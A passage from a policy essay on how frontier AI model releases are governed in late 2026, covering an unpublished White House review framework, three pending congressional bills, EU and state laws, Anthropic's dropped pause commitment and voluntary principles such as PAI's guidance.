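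The president's executive order of that month had seemed to rule this out. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for AI models. Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a system without an existing or new statute. But in July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that officials were dictating which organisations could use the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the White House approves releases. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

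The accompanying framework for testing models is voluntary and unpublished, so outsiders know about it through leaks. People briefed on it told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it provides for a 30-day government review before release, during which even the developer's own employees would have limited access to the model. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Various officials conduct the review, and the tests for hacking ability are secret.

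Washington therefore had the power PAI lacked, but no threshold that a developer could look up. Its framework also left out the releases that had worried PAI most. Axios reports that the framework excludes open models and, by its own terms, should not be read as restricting them after release. If that exclusion is taken literally, a company could avoid the review by publishing its weights. The reason for the exclusion may be partly practical. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that export controls on open models work only at certain points. The administration could remove Fable from public access because Anthropic was still running it.

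### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, there were three bills that would turn this informal control into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would limit release most directly, by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff announced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Independent organisations, not the government, would test the models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on such organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.

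The SAFE AI Act would supply more of the five parts than the other two. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline on 19 November that included civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Under the later discussion draft, the government would write the safety standards and place its own evaluators inside companies. It could also make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Coverage would remain the weak point, because people in the United States could download weights that a foreign developer published abroad. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three, but object that most of its measures would not start for 18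 months.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; enforcement since August 2026 | Yes, if the Commission acts against a particular model |
| EU code of practice | In use; signing is optional | Only under criteria the signatory sets |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Only if the developer's own framework does |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | No |
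| White House framework | Voluntary and unpublished | Not on paper, and it excludes open models |
| MONITOR Act | Announced 3 December; not law | Yes, without approval a developer could not release |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised in November; not law | Yes, the government could block a model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft; not law | Yes, the Commerce Secretary could block a model |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any of their bills that do not pass within weeks. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a competing draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic circulated its own competing draft. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that Anthropic's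 draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was.

### Later promises

Companies and governments kept making voluntary commitments while these laws took shape, and some improved on PAI's guidance in at least one respect. Under the G7's code of conduct, from its Hiroshima process, organisations should not deploy systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, but the code sets no threshold, much like PAI's guidance. Since 2025, however, the OECD has collected and published reports in which companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, answer the same questions about how they apply the code. PAI's yearly case examples might have done the same for its guidance. The companies write the answers themselves, so the reports show what they are willing to state in public, but readers can at least compare them.

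Anthropic made a firmer promise than the G7 or PAI had asked for, and then withdrew it. Its safety policy, first published in September 2023, committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever other developers did. In February 2026 it removed these unilateral commitments, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A developer that pauses alone is in the position of the company in the two-developer example that earns 50 while its rival publishes. The reasoning is sound if a rival is about to catch up, but any developer can use it as an excuse not to pause, and outsiders can seldom tell how close the rival is.

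Since January 2026, California had been able to penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework. Any law that enforces only what companies volunteer gives them a reason to promise less, and this may also have influenced Anthropic's change. But Anthropic gave a different reason, and the timing proves little.

On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, published the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland in September. There are ten principles, according to *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026). People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed, so the project included at least one leading developer, Anthropic, that PAI no longer lists as a partner. But the aim was "not to prescribe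 a regulatory system", according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The foundation describes the principles as values that people can use to judge their choices. One of its themes is "prudence at the frontier", which a developer could endorse and still go ahead with almost any launch. PAI's guidance has gaps, but it does tell companies to test whether others could remove the safeguards from an open model.

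### Whether soft norms succeed in other ways

Defenders of voluntary guidance can answer that its success shouldn't be judged by whether it became a binding limit. On this view, documents like PAI's give people common terms and let companies try out practices, and legislators can later write the ones that work into law. Something like this happened with written risk frameworks and reports of serious incidents, which are both among PAI's 22 guidelines. Companies first adopted or promised them voluntarily, and both are now legal duties in California and the EU. The NYU Stern Center makes a similar argument about the June 2026 executive order. It says the government benchmark, though part of a voluntary scheme, could measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a mandatory system would need.

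The argument is right about voluntary practice in general, but it gives PAI less credit than it first appears to. Anthropic had published its risk framework a month before PAI released the guidance, and legislators could copy from companies directly. Most of the practices that became law were ones that large developers already accepted. Those developers had not accepted an outside limit on release, and the governors of California and New York both blocked that part. PAI's guidance would have been most useful to legislators if it had included a detailed draft of such a limit, with a threshold they could debate, but it did not.

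Critics make the opposite charge, that voluntary schemes let companies postpone regulation. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations sent a letter to Senate leaders. They called companies' recent transparency commitments a step forward, but wrote that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted mandatory government standards and independent audits. The letter fairly describes the limits of voluntary promises, but it is not evidence that PAI delayed any law, and PAI presented its guidance from the start as an addition to regulation.

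Shared vocabulary is easier to test, for example with the word "frontier". PAI and Meta already meant different things by it. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how it compares with its rivals, and the White House framework covers only closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro could therefore be a frontier model under the definition on PAI's website but not under the White House's, because anyone can download it.
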